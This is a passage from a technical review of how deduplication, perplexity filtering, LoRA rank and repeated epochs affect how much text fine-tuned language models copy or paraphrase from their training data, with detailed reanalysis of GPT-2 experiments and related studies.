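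Developers with different goals may also disagree about whether to remove pages that share a template. In Li and colleagues' data, some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages built on one template, such as tax calculators for different places or reference pages for different colours. In the most repetitive clusters, almost every page counted as a duplicate. Keeping only one page from a cluster of tax calculators would remove the repeated text that worries a developer concerned about copying, but it would also remove local tax rates that another developer wants the model to learn.

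But embeddings don't reliably find templates. After removing similar prompts with embeddings, Hayrapetyan and colleagues applied a separate filter for prompts that share an unusually long beginning, which reduced one of their datasets from 111,643 prompts to 93,570. The removed prompts had passed the embedding filter either because their similarity scores were below 0.9 or because k-means had put them in different clusters.

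### Long documents

Many embedding models process only the beginning of a long text. NVIDIA's example settings cut texts off at 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. Two papers with similar introductions would look like duplicates even if their results differed, and a passage copied near the end would not affect the similarity score.

The limit can also exclude the final response, which is the most important part of a conversation. In Meta's fine-tuning data for Llama 3, the average example had 846 tokens, and about 536 of them came before the final response. A program that read only the first 512 tokens of such an example would miss the entire response.

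*ManufactuBERT* splits documents into pieces of 512 tokens, embeds each piece and averages the embeddings, so that no text is cut off. But averaging reduces the effect of a shared passage on the similarity score. For example, two documents might have ten pieces each and share one identical piece, while all the other pieces are unrelated and have cosines of 0. The cosine between the two averages is then only 0.1. In real collections, documents from one field would score higher, but more because of their common subject than because of the copied piece. Comparing the pieces with each other would find the shared passage, but it would take 100 comparisons for this pair instead of one.

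### Comparing gradients

Comparing gradients is a more direct way to find examples that would have the same effect on the model. Kazdan and colleagues found that the gradients of translations tend to become more similar as models become more capable. Comparing gradients could account for such differences between models, whereas an embedding filter gives the same result whichever model the developer plans to train.

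Comparing documents by their gradients is difficult mainly because gradients are so large. For the smallest GPT-2, a single gradient has 124 million values and takes up about half a gigabyte. Storing gradients for 200,000 documents would take about 100 terabytes, compared with 0.3 gigabytes for embeddings of 384 values. Calculating the gradients also takes about as much computation as training on the whole collection once. Developers can compress gradients or calculate them for only some of the parameters, but this makes the comparison less exact. Gradients also change during training, so two documents with different gradients at the start of fine-tuning may have similar ones later.

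Researchers use gradients to choose fine-tuning data, but mainly to find examples that should help with a particular task, not to remove examples that resemble each other. Kazdan and colleagues used gradients to study duplication but did not build a filter from them. For practical use, they propose using the similarity of neighbouring embeddings, which takes far less compute, to estimate how much independent content a collection has.

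### Evidence on reuse

There is direct evidence that semantic removal makes training more efficient, but only indirect evidence that it reduces reuse. Abbas and colleagues measured accuracy, perplexity and the amount of computation used. They cite earlier work to suggest that removing duplicates may discourage memorisation, but they did not test whether their models copied less.

Some later papers give SemDeDup more credit than this. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) cites *SemDeDup* as showing that removing semantically similar text can further reduce memorisation. Its own experiment removed repeated email addresses from fine-tuning data, so it tested the effect of identical strings. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of video models, describes removing about 30% of the training videos with a version of SemDeDup.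 The expected benefits it lists include a lower chance of memorising particular videos, more balanced data and more efficient training.

Indirect evidence gives good reason to use strict thresholds. The templated pages that SemDeDup removed from C4 are similar to the fuzzy duplicates that Shilov and colleagues found to increase memorisation, so removing them should reduce verbatim reuse. But a filter based on wording could find many of the same pages. The pages that only an embedding filter finds, such as loose paraphrases, contribute much less to memorisation of exact wording, at least in small models.

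Those additional pages might matter more for paraphrase and idea reuse. To test this, researchers would need to fine-tune one model after semantic removal and another after deleting the same number of documents at random, then compare both models' output with the full original collection. Abbas and colleagues used random deletion as a control, but compared only perplexity and accuracy.

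## The GPT-2 experiments: reuse before and after removal

The most direct evidence on removal comes from two experiments that Lee and colleagues ran on the smallest GPT-2. In the first, they removed COVID-19 papers that closely resembled others in the fine-tuning collection, and the model reused text from that collection about a quarter less often. In the second, they removed documents that GPT-2 already predicted well before fine-tuning, and reuse of the pretraining data fell by more than 40%. The first experiment's evidence is fairly convincing for reuse overall, but not for exact copying. The second is harder to interpret because one of its comparison models had an unusually high reuse rate.

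### The three fine-tuned models

The researchers trained the patent, COVID-19 and arXiv models with the same settings, using one stretch of text per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. They held back a fifth of each collection as test data and planned to stop training if test loss exceeded training loss by more than 20%. Training lasted 32,300 steps on patent claims, 44,000 on COVID-19 papers and 30,000 on arXiv abstracts. Each model then generated 10,000 documents with each of the three decoding methods, and the researchers searched both the fine-tuning collection and the recreated pretraining data for matches.

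The table gives the percentage of outputs with a match of any kind.

| Model | Decoding | Matches with pretraining data | Matches with fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | Temperature | 0.68% | – |
| | Top-k | 1.35% | – |
| | Top-p | 1.17% | – |
| Patent claims | Temperature | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| | Top-k | 3.32% | 0.02% |
| | Top-p | 2.24% | 0.03% |
| COVID-19 papers | Temperature | 0.12% | 1.75% |
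| | Top-k | 2.01% | 10.79% |
| | Top-p | 1.38% | 6.88% |
| arXiv abstracts | Temperature | 0% | 0.03% |
| | Top-k | 0.01% | 0% |
| | Top-p | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Fine-tuning almost ended exact copying from the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, 182 of 30,000 outputs contained a verbatim match, and afterwards only 2 of 90,000 did. Paraphrase and idea reuse of the pretraining data increased in two of the models, from 138 cases in 30,000 outputs for the original GPT-2 to 613 for the patent model and 349 for the COVID-19 model. Penn State describes this increase as a general effect of fine-tuning, but the arXiv model had only three cases.

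The COVID-19 model stood out for reusing its fine-tuning data. Of its 1,942 matches, 161 were verbatim, 1,026 were paraphrases and 755 were reused ideas. A search for exact copies would have missed more than nine-tenths of them. Top-k sampling produced about six times as many matches as plain random sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that discarding unlikely tokens, as top-k sampling does, makes a model more likely to produce continuations it has memorised.

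The patent results are odd because one would expect text in the style of a patent claim to resemble other claims more than it resembles web pages. Under top-k sampling, 332 of the patent model's 10,000 outputs matched web pages, but only 2 matched patent claims. The detector requires at least 150 characters on each side of a match, so many single claims may be too short for it, but that doesn't explain why plain random sampling produced 49 matches with the same claims. The researchers offer no explanation, so the patent model's low rates are weak evidence that it rarely reuses its fine-tuning data.

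### Two suspected causes

To explain why similar training led to such different results, the researchers compared the three collections. The COVID-19 papers were more than twice as similar to each other as the patent claims or the abstracts were, measured by the average tf-idf cosine between pairs of documents. The original GPT-2 predicted patent claims best, then COVID-19 papers, then abstracts. Reuse of pretraining data followed the same order, averaging 2.04%, 1.17% and 0.01% across the decoding methods.

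Three collections are too few to establish either pattern. Three things can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings agree one time in six. The collections also differ in subject, length and how formulaic the writing is.

The training settings make it less likely that the COVID-19 results came from the model going over the same papers many times. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at once, so 44,000 steps cover at most 45 million tokens, or about 280 for each of the 160,000 papers left after the researchers set aside the test data. The first five paragraphs of a paper are usually longer than that. The model therefore probably saw most papers no more than once, and if it saw a passage many times, this was mainly because many papers contain it.

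The planned stopping rule did not detect the reuse. The COVID-19 model finished with a training loss of 2.60 and a test loss of 2.68, a gap of 3%. The arXiv model, which hardly reused any text, had a gap of 14%. A small gap usually suggests that a model has not memorised particular documents, but memorising training papers lowers both losses if the test data contains near-duplicates of them.

### Removing similar papers

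The first experiment used only the collection of 200,000 COVID-19 papers. Lee and colleagues removed 11,120 of them, or 5.6%, because their tf-idf cosine similarity with another paper was above 0.8. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on the remaining 188,880 papers and another on 188,880 papers chosen at random. Both models trained for about 42,390 steps and generated 5,000 documents with each decoding method. If the random papers came from the same 200,000, the second model trained on about 10,500 of the papers that the filter removed.

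| Decoding | Kind of reuse | Random papers | Similar papers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Verbatim | 15 | 10 |
| | Paraphrase | 64 | 49 |
| | Idea | 22 | 25 |
| | All | 101 | 84 |
| Top-k | Verbatim | 11 | 11 |
| | Paraphrase | 301 | 203 |
| | Idea | 238 | 184 |
| | All | 550 | 398 |
| Top-p | Verbatim | 21 | 11 |
| | Paraphrase | 190 | 153 |
| | Idea | 111 | 94 |
| | All | 322 | 258 |

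Reuse fell by 17% under plain random sampling, 28% under top-k and 20% under top-p. Across all 15,000 outputs, it fell by 24%, from 973 cases to 740. This is a large drop given that only 5.6% of the papers were swapped for others. If every paper contributed equally to reuse, the swap should have made almost no difference.

The researchers checked the totals with Pearson's chi-squared test. For two equal groups of outputs with *a* and *b* cases of reuse, the statistic is

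χ² = (a − b)² / ((a + b)(1 − r)),

where *r* is the share of all outputs, in both groups together, that contain reuse. For plain random sampling, this is 17² ÷ (185 × 0.9815), or 1.59. If the two models really had the same reuse rate, a difference this large or larger would occur with a probability of 0.207, so chance could easily explain it. The probability is 0.006 for top-p and below 0.00001 for top-k.

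The filter may also work under plain random sampling, even though the fall in reuse there was not statistically significant. The fall was 17%, close to the 20% under top-p, but there were only about a third as many cases. A standard approximation puts the true change between a fall of 38% and a rise of 11%. For top-k, which has the most cases, the range is a fall of 18% to 36%.

These calculations cover only the luck involved in sampling outputs from two finished models. They don't cover the luck in training, such as the order of the documents, which could make two models differ even if they had the same training data. The paper gives only one result per condition, so there is no direct measure of this. But the original COVID-19 model provides a rough check, since the researchers trained it in nearly the same way without a filter:

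| Decoding | Original model, 200,000 papers | Random 188,880 papers | Similar papers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.75% | 2.02% | 1.68% |
| Top-k | 10.79% | 11.00% | 7.96% |
| Top-p | 6.88% | 6.44% | 5.16% |

With top-k and top-p sampling, the two models trained without the filter have similar reuse rates, and the filtered model's rate is well below both. This makes it much less likely that the comparison model's rate was high by chance. But with plain random sampling, the filtered model is hardly better than the original.

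Even with top-k sampling, about one in thirteen outputs from the filtered model still contained a match. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not eliminate reuse.

### Exact copying and the licence notice

The researchers conclude that restricting similarity can reduce every kind of reuse. Summed over the decoding methods, verbatim reuse fell from 47 cases to 32, paraphrase from 555 to 405, and idea reuse from 371 to 303. But under plain random sampling, idea reuse rose from 22 to 25, which could easily be due to chance, and under top-k, verbatim reuse stayed at 11.

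The same test on these sums gives a probability below 0.00001 for paraphrase reuse, about 0.008 for idea reuse and about 0.09 for verbatim reuse. Verbatim reuse fell the most in percentage terms, by 32%, but this figure is based on only 15 cases, 10 of them from top-p.

A stronger reason to doubt it is that the two models trained without the filter differ from each other by more than the filtered model differs from the comparison model. The original COVID-19 model copied verbatim in 0.54% of its outputs, the comparison model in 0.31% and the filtered model in 0.21%. Sampling of outputs is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.54% and 0.31%, so the gap probably arose in training.

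For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch five times on the same data. The number of deleted sequences that each model could still complete was fairly stable, ranging from 60,035 to 66,077, but only 34,185 sequences were common to all five. Such differences largely cancel out in a count of tens of thousands, but a count of 47 could change noticeably depending on whether the model happened to memorise one common paragraph.

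When the researchers read the verbatim matches, they found that most were strings that recur throughout the collection. Part of the BMJ licence notice, for example, occurs 588 times. The filter scores whole documents, so it would rarely remove the notice. Suppose two papers have five paragraphs each, all with the same weight, and share only the notice. Their tf-idf cosine is 1/5, or 0.2, so both papers stay. Four of the five paragraphs would have to match for the score to reach 0.8.

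This may be why verbatim reuse did not fall under top-k. The researchers don't report how many copies of the notice the filter removed, or how many of the remaining matches came from the notice. Deleting shared strings of 50 tokens would be a better test of whether repetition causes exact copying.

Paraphrase reuse, by contrast, fell from 301 cases to 203 under top-k alone. This is somewhat surprising, since a tf-idf filter removes documents that share words, and Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording mainly strengthens a model's memory of exact sequences. A model that has partly memorised a passage may reproduce it with some words changed, which the detector would count as a paraphrase. Removing near-duplicates could also make the model remember the content itself less well. The counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

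### Removing familiar documents

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reduce reuse of the pretraining data, and used low perplexity as a rough sign that a document resembles it. For a text of *m* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/m) Σ ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)),

where p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave to token *n* after reading the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

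The researchers moved a window along the text, so the model saw only part of what came before. They used windows of 512 tokens to compare whole collections, but only 50 to score individual COVID-19 papers, because many papers had fewer than 512 tokens. With a 50-token window, the score depends mostly on how predictable the phrasing is from one sentence to the next.

They then removed the 30% of documents with the lowest perplexity from the patent claims and the COVID-19 papers, and trained a model on the rest of each collection. For comparison, they trained another model for each collection on the same number of documents, chosen without regard to perplexity. Both patent models used 189,000 claims and 22,000 steps, and both COVID-19 models used 140,000 papers and 40,850 steps. The arXiv model reused almost no text, so they left it out.

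The table shows how many of 5,000 outputs matched the pretraining data. The last column gives the probabilities that the researchers report.

| Model | Decoding | Perplexity ignored | Low perplexity removed | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent claims | Temperature | 37 | 20 | −46% | 0.002 |
| | Top-k | 218 | 133 | −39% | <0.00001 |
| | Top-p | 125 | 68 or 86 | −46% or −31% | 0.007 |
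| COVID-19 papers | Temperature | 13 | 5 | −62% | 0.059 |
| | Top-k | 173 | 92 | −47% | <0.00001 |
| | Top-p | 118 | 60 | −49% | 0.00002 |

The paper gives two inconsistent totals for patents under top-p. The results table lists 41 paraphrases and 27 reused ideas, a total of 68, but the appendix with the statistical tests gives 86. The reported p-value of 0.007 fits 86, and with 68 it would be about 0.00003. The percentages next to 41 and 27 are correct for those counts, so someone probably swapped the digits of 68 before running the test. The fall is statistically significant with either total. The first row also appears to contain a misprint, because its counts give a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.002.

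All six totals fell, and so did every individual count of paraphrase and idea reuse. Verbatim reuse had little room to fall, because fine-tuning had already removed nearly all of it. The patent models had no verbatim cases with or without the filter. The COVID-19 models had five under top-p before filtering and none after, but five cases are too few to show an effect, especially if several were copies of the same passage.

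The check against the original models is less favourable to the filter this time. Averaged over the three decoding methods, 1.17% of the original COVID-19 model's outputs matched the pretraining data, compared with 2.03% for the comparison model and 1.05% for the filtered model. The filter seems to have barely reduced reuse relative to the original. Under top-k, for example, the three rates are 2.01%, 3.46% and 1.84%.

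It is unclear why the comparison model had such a high rate. It trained on fewer papers than the original, but for nearly as many steps. Sampling of outputs is very unlikely to produce a difference this large, so either the smaller collection or chance in training must have had a considerable effect. The filtered model also trained on a smaller collection, so comparing it directly with the comparison model is still the fairest test available. But a single pair of models can't show how much of the difference between them is due to the filter.

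The result for patents is more convincing. The average was 2.04% for the original model, 2.53% for the comparison model, and 1.47% for the filtered model, or 1.59% if the higher count is correct. Both newer models trained for about a third fewer steps than the original, so they may have kept more of what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. That would have raised their rates, but the filtered model still had the lowest.

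### Why familiar text might matter

Later work makes it plausible that fine-tuning a model on familiar text leads it to reproduce text it memorized in pretraining, as Lee and colleagues suspected. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) found that commercial models fine-tuned on novels they had probably seen in pretraining began to reproduce long passages from other authors' books. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had little such effect.

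An experiment with email addresses shows in more detail what kind of text can lead a model to reproduce something from earlier in its training. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted addresses, each only once. They saved the model at regular intervals and tested which addresses it would produce. Some addresses did not appear in its output soon after it trained on them but did appear later.

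The researchers found 177 such cases. For each one, they went back to the last saved model that had not produced the address, deleted upcoming training text that contained names from the address, and trained again. The retrained models produced only 10 of the 177 addresses. Later text that shares a few words with an older passage can therefore make the model reproduce that passage. But the addresses came from the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't show that this also happens with passages from pretraining.

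It also shows the effect of shared wording, which perplexity measures only indirectly. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested how often predictable text has an exact source. They had a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue extracts from Wikipedia articles, and collected every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these runs occurred in the model's training data. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs.

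The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the search tool split words into tokens differently from the model. The runs also came from text the model wrote, whereas the GPT-2 filter scores documents that people wrote. Still, the result supports the suspicion that many of the documents the filter removed were merely conventional.

The filter could also have reduced reuse by making the model forget more of its pretraining data, whether or not it revived fewer old passages. It left only the less predictable documents for training, and text that a model finds surprising changes its parameters more. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* that training only on predictable tokens reduces forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems and excluded from the loss all tokens with a perplexity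 above 2.5, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. This reduced the overall change in the model's parameters from 17.75 to 0.55. Average performance on other tasks dropped by 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 0.2% when the model trained on the predictable tokens alone.

Wu and colleagues treat forgetting as damage. Some forgetting is useful to a developer who wants a model to stop reusing web text, but the model may forget more than the passages it would otherwise copy. If the filter works by causing forgetting, it could also reduce the model's general ability. The GPT-2 study has no measurements that would show such a loss.

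A third possibility is that the filtered models wrote less like the web. The documents that GPT-2 predicted best were presumably those closest to web pages in style and subject. A model fine-tuned without them would write in a more technical style, and its output would match fewer web pages by chance. One published match for the patent model pairs a generated claim about a processor with a stock sentence about a memory that stores instructions. A model hardly needs to have memorized a particular page to produce such a match.

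Comparing the output with web pages that GPT-2 never saw would help to distinguish a change in style from the other two explanations. If matches with those pages fell just as much, the change in style would be the cause.

### What the comparison models control for

Training the comparison models on equally large collections was a good decision. Unlike a comparison with the original models, this rules out less data and fewer training steps as explanations for the reduction. It doesn't rule out changes in the collection's content. Those changes matter more for the perplexity filter because it removes nearly a third of the documents and chooses them by how ordinary they are.

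The researchers tested only one similarity threshold, 0.8. Testing several would have made the similarity result more convincing. If near-duplicates cause the reuse, removing papers above 0.9 should reduce it a little, and removing those above 0.7 should reduce it more, at least until the filter starts removing papers that only share a subject. The filter compared words, and the researchers didn't try one based on embeddings, so we don't know whether comparing meaning would have reduced paraphrase and idea reuse further.

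They also did not test the two filters together or measure each filter's effect on the other source of reuse. For the COVID-19 model under top-k, matches with the fine-tuning data were more than five times as common as matches with the pretraining data, so the similarity filter addresses the larger source of reuse. But a paper that GPT-2 predicts well may also resemble many other papers. The two filters would then remove some of the same documents, and using both would reduce reuse by less than the sum of their separate effects.

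The researchers fine-tuned only models with 124 million parameters because they lacked the computing resources for larger ones. In their tests of GPT-2 before fine-tuning, the two larger versions generally reused more text than the two smaller ones. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other models.

They also didn't assess the quality of the output. A model can avoid matching its training data by writing incoherently, so a lower reuse rate is an improvement only if the text is about as good as before. The similarity filter seems unlikely to have reduced quality much, since it kept 94% of the papers and most of those it removed had a close counterpart elsewhere in the collection. The perplexity filter is riskier because it removes the most conventional examples of the writing the developer wants the model to learn.

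## How the fine-tuning method and the amount of repetition change the result

In their GPT-2 removal experiments, Lee and colleagues updated all of the model's weights (full fine-tuning), and the model probably saw most COVID-19 papers at most once. Many developers instead use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and go through their data several times. Both choices affect how much text the model reuses, and therefore how much reuse removal can prevent. Repetition greatly increases reuse under full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, it has little effect when there are few added weights, but can increase reuse almost as much as under full fine-tuning when there are many.

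### Repeated examples under full fine-tuning

Wang and Li measured the effect of repetition directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers from 2023, which are too recent to have been in its pretraining data. They kept the size of the dataset constant and varied the number of copies of each example from 1 to 20. A dataset of 1,000 examples contains 500 different texts if each appears twice, and 50 if each appears 20 times. They prompted each fine-tuned model with only a start marker, generated 1,000 texts, and searched them for reuse with the detector from the GPT-2 study.

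After full fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 reused training text more often as the number of copies increased. At 20 copies, more than half of the outputs contained a paraphrase of a training text, compared with 3.4% for the COVID-19 model. Some of these outputs were probably nearly verbatim, since some outputs at five or more copies had an embedding similarity of nearly 1.0 to a training text.

With ten copies of each example, verbatim and paraphrase reuse both increased with model size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested removing similar examples only on the smallest model, so a larger model trained in the same way might have had more reuse to prevent.

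The experiment overstates how much removing copies alone could reduce reuse, because the number of different texts fell as the number of copies rose. A model trained on only 50 different texts has little other material to draw on, so some of the increase in reuse probably comes from the lack of variety. Deleting extra copies from a real collection would not add any new texts.

### Training fewer weights with LoRA

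LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. If W₀ is a matrix of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + *s*BA,

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The developer chooses the rank *r*, which is usually much smaller than *d* and *k*. Training changes only A and B. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, for example, has 589,824 weights, but at rank 16 LoRA trains only 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576 values, or about 4% as many.

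Wang and Li found almost no reuse with LoRA at rank 16, at any model size or number of copies. They found the same with what they call head-only tuning, which trains only the output layer and the two layers before it. Even with 20 copies of each example, the similarity between a LoRA model's output and the closest training text was typically 0.4 to 0.5. They also tried six LoRA settings on the smallest GPT-2, with ranks from 4 to 32, and no output scored above 0.76.

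Removing similar examples could therefore reduce reuse much more under full fine-tuning than under these LoRA settings. If a detector finds no reuse in 1,000 outputs, the rate of detectable reuse is probably below 0.3%, so removing duplicates could lower it by a fraction of a percentage point at most.

LoRA's advantage may be partly due to weaker training. Wang and Li give a single learning rate, 0.0002, for all three methods, although LoRA often works best with a higher rate than full fine-tuning. They also tested the smallest GPT-2 on conversations between patients and doctors, and report that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. But the ROUGE-L score against the doctors' real answers was 0.081 before fine-tuning, 0.084 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and 0.082 after LoRA. The model seems to have learned little with either method, so these scores aren't evidence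 that LoRA reduces reuse without reducing learning.

Wang and Li got better results on the same conversations with two Llama 3 models, of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. LoRA clearly improved both models' answers. The smaller model's output was typically less similar to the training texts than before fine-tuning, and fewer than five of the larger model's outputs scored above 0.8. However, Wang and Li did not repeat any examples or try full fine-tuning in these runs, so the results don't show how duplicates affect LoRA fine-tuning in a newer model.

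### Higher ranks and stronger tests

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested LoRA on newer models with repeated examples. They mixed patient records into a collection of medical questions and answers, and included a random 30% of the records ten times each. After fine-tuning, they gave the model between 10 and 500 tokens of a record and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared n-grams.

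The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average across five medical tests, and was 43% before fine-tuning. The figures for full fine-tuning come from a separate experiment on the same model.

| Fine-tuning method | Memorised, one copy | Memorised, ten copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 1.3% | 2% | 51% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.7% | 6% | 51% |
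| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.6% | 38% | 51% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 3.1% | 51% | 51% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 3.5% | 58% | 54% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 4.1% | 62% | 53% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.2% | 62% | 54% |

With LoRA at rank 4, repeating a record hardly mattered, but at rank 1,024, LoRA memorised as much as full fine-tuning. This makes sense because the number of values LoRA trains is proportional to the rank. Bossy and colleagues normally used rank 16, which gave an update with about 0.8% as many values as the whole model, so an update at rank 1,024 would have about half as many values as the model.

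Because the researchers chose the repeated records at random, the difference between the two columns gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing nine of ten copies. Under full fine-tuning, the share of memorised continuations would fall from 62% to about 4%. Removal would still be very useful at rank 64, where the share would fall from 38% to about 3%, but it would help much less at rank 16 and hardly at all at rank 4. Low ranks also kept most of the improvement in accuracy, so a developer who uses one may get much of the benefit of removal without deleting anything.

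But a low rank alone doesn't guarantee this. Bossy and colleagues report baseline figures of 29% to 42% for the repeated records in four other experiments on the same model, all apparently at rank 16, compared with 6% in the table. They found that a poorly chosen learning rate can lead to considerable memorisation under LoRA, although still less than under full fine-tuning.

The benefit of LoRA also varied between models and datasets. LoRA reduced memorisation much more in Llama 2 7B than in Mistral 7B, a model of the same size. For Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on summaries of lawsuits, the memorisation score was 0.55 with full fine-tuning and 0.17 with LoRA. On questions about financial reports, the scores were 0.55 and 0.50. The researchers suspect that unsuitable default settings affected the financial results.

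These findings seem to conflict with Wang and Li's result that repetition makes no difference under LoRA. Bossy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may be too small for the effect to appear. The tests also differ. Wang and Li looked for reuse in text the models wrote without a real prompt. Bossy and colleagues prompted the models with up to 500 tokens of the record itself, which tests memorisation rather than ordinary reuse. Wang and Li's results are therefore more direct evidence about ordinary output, but only for small models and low LoRA ranks.

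Nobody has fully explained why LoRA reduces memorisation. Bossy and colleagues discuss the possibility that a small correction has room for the patterns that many examples share but not for the details of each one. This would fit the effect of rank and explain why repetition matters more at higher ranks, where there is room for particular texts and training on the same text again can strengthen what the correction has stored of it.

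### Differences between tasks

The amount of reuse also depends on the fine-tuning task. Zeng and colleagues ran their test, which prompts a model with the beginnings of training inputs, on publicly available fine-tuned models. The match rate was 20.7% for a model that summarises news and 19.6% for one that answers medical questions in dialogue. It was 0.3% or less for two models that answer questions about a text, and zero for models that translate and for models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

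Those models differed in design and training data as well as in task. To isolate the effect of the task, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on each one. The match rate rose only from 0.78% to 0.80% when the model was trained to classify film reviews, and it stayed at zero for translation. The rises for news summaries and medical dialogue were large. They also fine-tuned the model on customer reviews of rented clothes, once to summarise the reviews and once to classify them. The summarising model memorised more, although the input texts were the same.

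They suggest that a model needs most of the details of a text to summarise it, but only a few to classify it as positive or negative. They also fine-tuned versions of T5 with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that memorisation rose with model size for summaries and dialogue, but not significantly for the tasks where it was already low. A developer who trains a classifier therefore has little reason to remove similar documents to prevent reuse, however repetitive the collection is. This does not apply to models trained to write long text, such as the patent and COVID-19 models.

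### Repeated passes over the data

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Each epoch repeats every document once, so the number of times a model trains on a text is

exposures = copies × epochs.

If a passage occurs in two documents, training for three epochs exposes the model to it six times. Removing one of the documents halves this to three, but training for six epochs brings it back to six.

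A developer can accidentally undo the benefit of removing near-copies by keeping the number of training steps the same. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents consists of 5,000 pairs of near-copies. Three epochs use 30,000 documents, counting repeats, and each text appears six times. If the developer removes one document from each pair but still trains on 30,000 documents, training takes six epochs, and each text still appears six times.

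This problem is much smaller if only a few documents are duplicates. If 500 of the 10,000 documents are extra copies, removing them leaves 9,500, and training on 30,000 documents takes about 3.2 epochs. The model then sees a passage that occurred twice about 3.2 times instead of six, and every other passage about 3.2 times instead of three. The COVID-19 experiment was closer to this case, since the filter removed only 5.6% of the papers.

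The effect of removing copies also depends on the number of epochs. The Hubble results on pretraining give a rough idea of how, if repeating a passage in another epoch has the same effect as adding another copy. After a single epoch, a filter that reduces four copies to one lowers the membership inference AUC only from 0.56 to 0.54. After 16 epochs, the same filter reduces the exposures from 64 to 16 and the AUC from 0.996 to 0.73. After 64 epochs, it reduces the exposures from 256 to 64, which still leaves the AUC at 0.996. The numbers for fine-tuning would be different, but removal should again help most at an intermediate number of epochs.

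Experiments on fine-tuning differ greatly in the number of exposures:

| Experiment | Epochs | Most copies of one text | Exposures | Exposures with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li, GPT-2 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Bossy and colleagues, federated training | 5 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Joshi and Smith, email addresses | 3 | 879 | 2,637 | 3 |

In federated training, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Bossy and colleagues simulated this with three participants, each of which trained on its own data once per round. Memorisation rose with every round under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the data stayed the same.

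### Removing repeated email addresses

Joshi and Smith used deduplication as a comparison for another remedy, which they call randomised masking. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The emails contained 24,480 different addresses, and the most common one appeared 879 times.

For masking, they kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with an invented address. Each invented address kept one part of the original, such as the first name, and took the rest at random from lists. For deduplication, they removed the email headers that contained repeated addresses but kept the text of the messages. They then gave each model 16,000 extracts from ordinary web pages and counted the real Enron addresses in its output.

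The table shows averages over 30 saved versions of each model. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training data | Real addresses produced | Perplexity, unseen Enron emails | Perplexity, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 0.308% | 6.4 | 605 |
| Repeated addresses masked | 0.049% | 6.8 | 585 |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 8.0 | 532 |

These percentages correspond to about 75, 12 and 21 addresses. By the end of training, masking had reduced the number by 88% and deduplication by 74%. Removing repetition greatly reduced the leakage of exact strings, even in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the data three times.

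Deduplication worsened the model's predictions of unseen Enron emails more than masking did, raising perplexity by 24%, compared with 6% for masking. This was probably because the unseen emails still had their headers, while many of the emails the deduplicated model trained on did not. The deduplicated model did best of the three on Wikipedia text, so deduplication doesn't seem to have damaged its general command of English.

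The missing headers also complicate the leakage result. A model trained on fewer headers may write fewer email addresses of any kind, and would then leak fewer real ones even if it had memorized them just as well. Masking avoids this problem because the training data still has an address everywhere one belongs. But masking works because addresses have a simple structure that a program can imitate, and Joshi and Smith acknowledge that it would be much harder to replace ordinary sentences this way and keep the text coherent.

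### Deduplication on artificial languages

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares deduplication with a method that changes the training data after every epoch. The researchers mostly used artificial languages, whose sentences are strings of digits or letters. In one language, a rule replaces a symbol with "8 7" 95% of the time and with "9 8 7" the other 5%. Uneven probabilities like these make some strings occur many times in the training data. They fine-tuned models such as Mistral 7B on up to 1,024 strings for 50 epochs, and measured learning by the models' loss on new strings from the same language.

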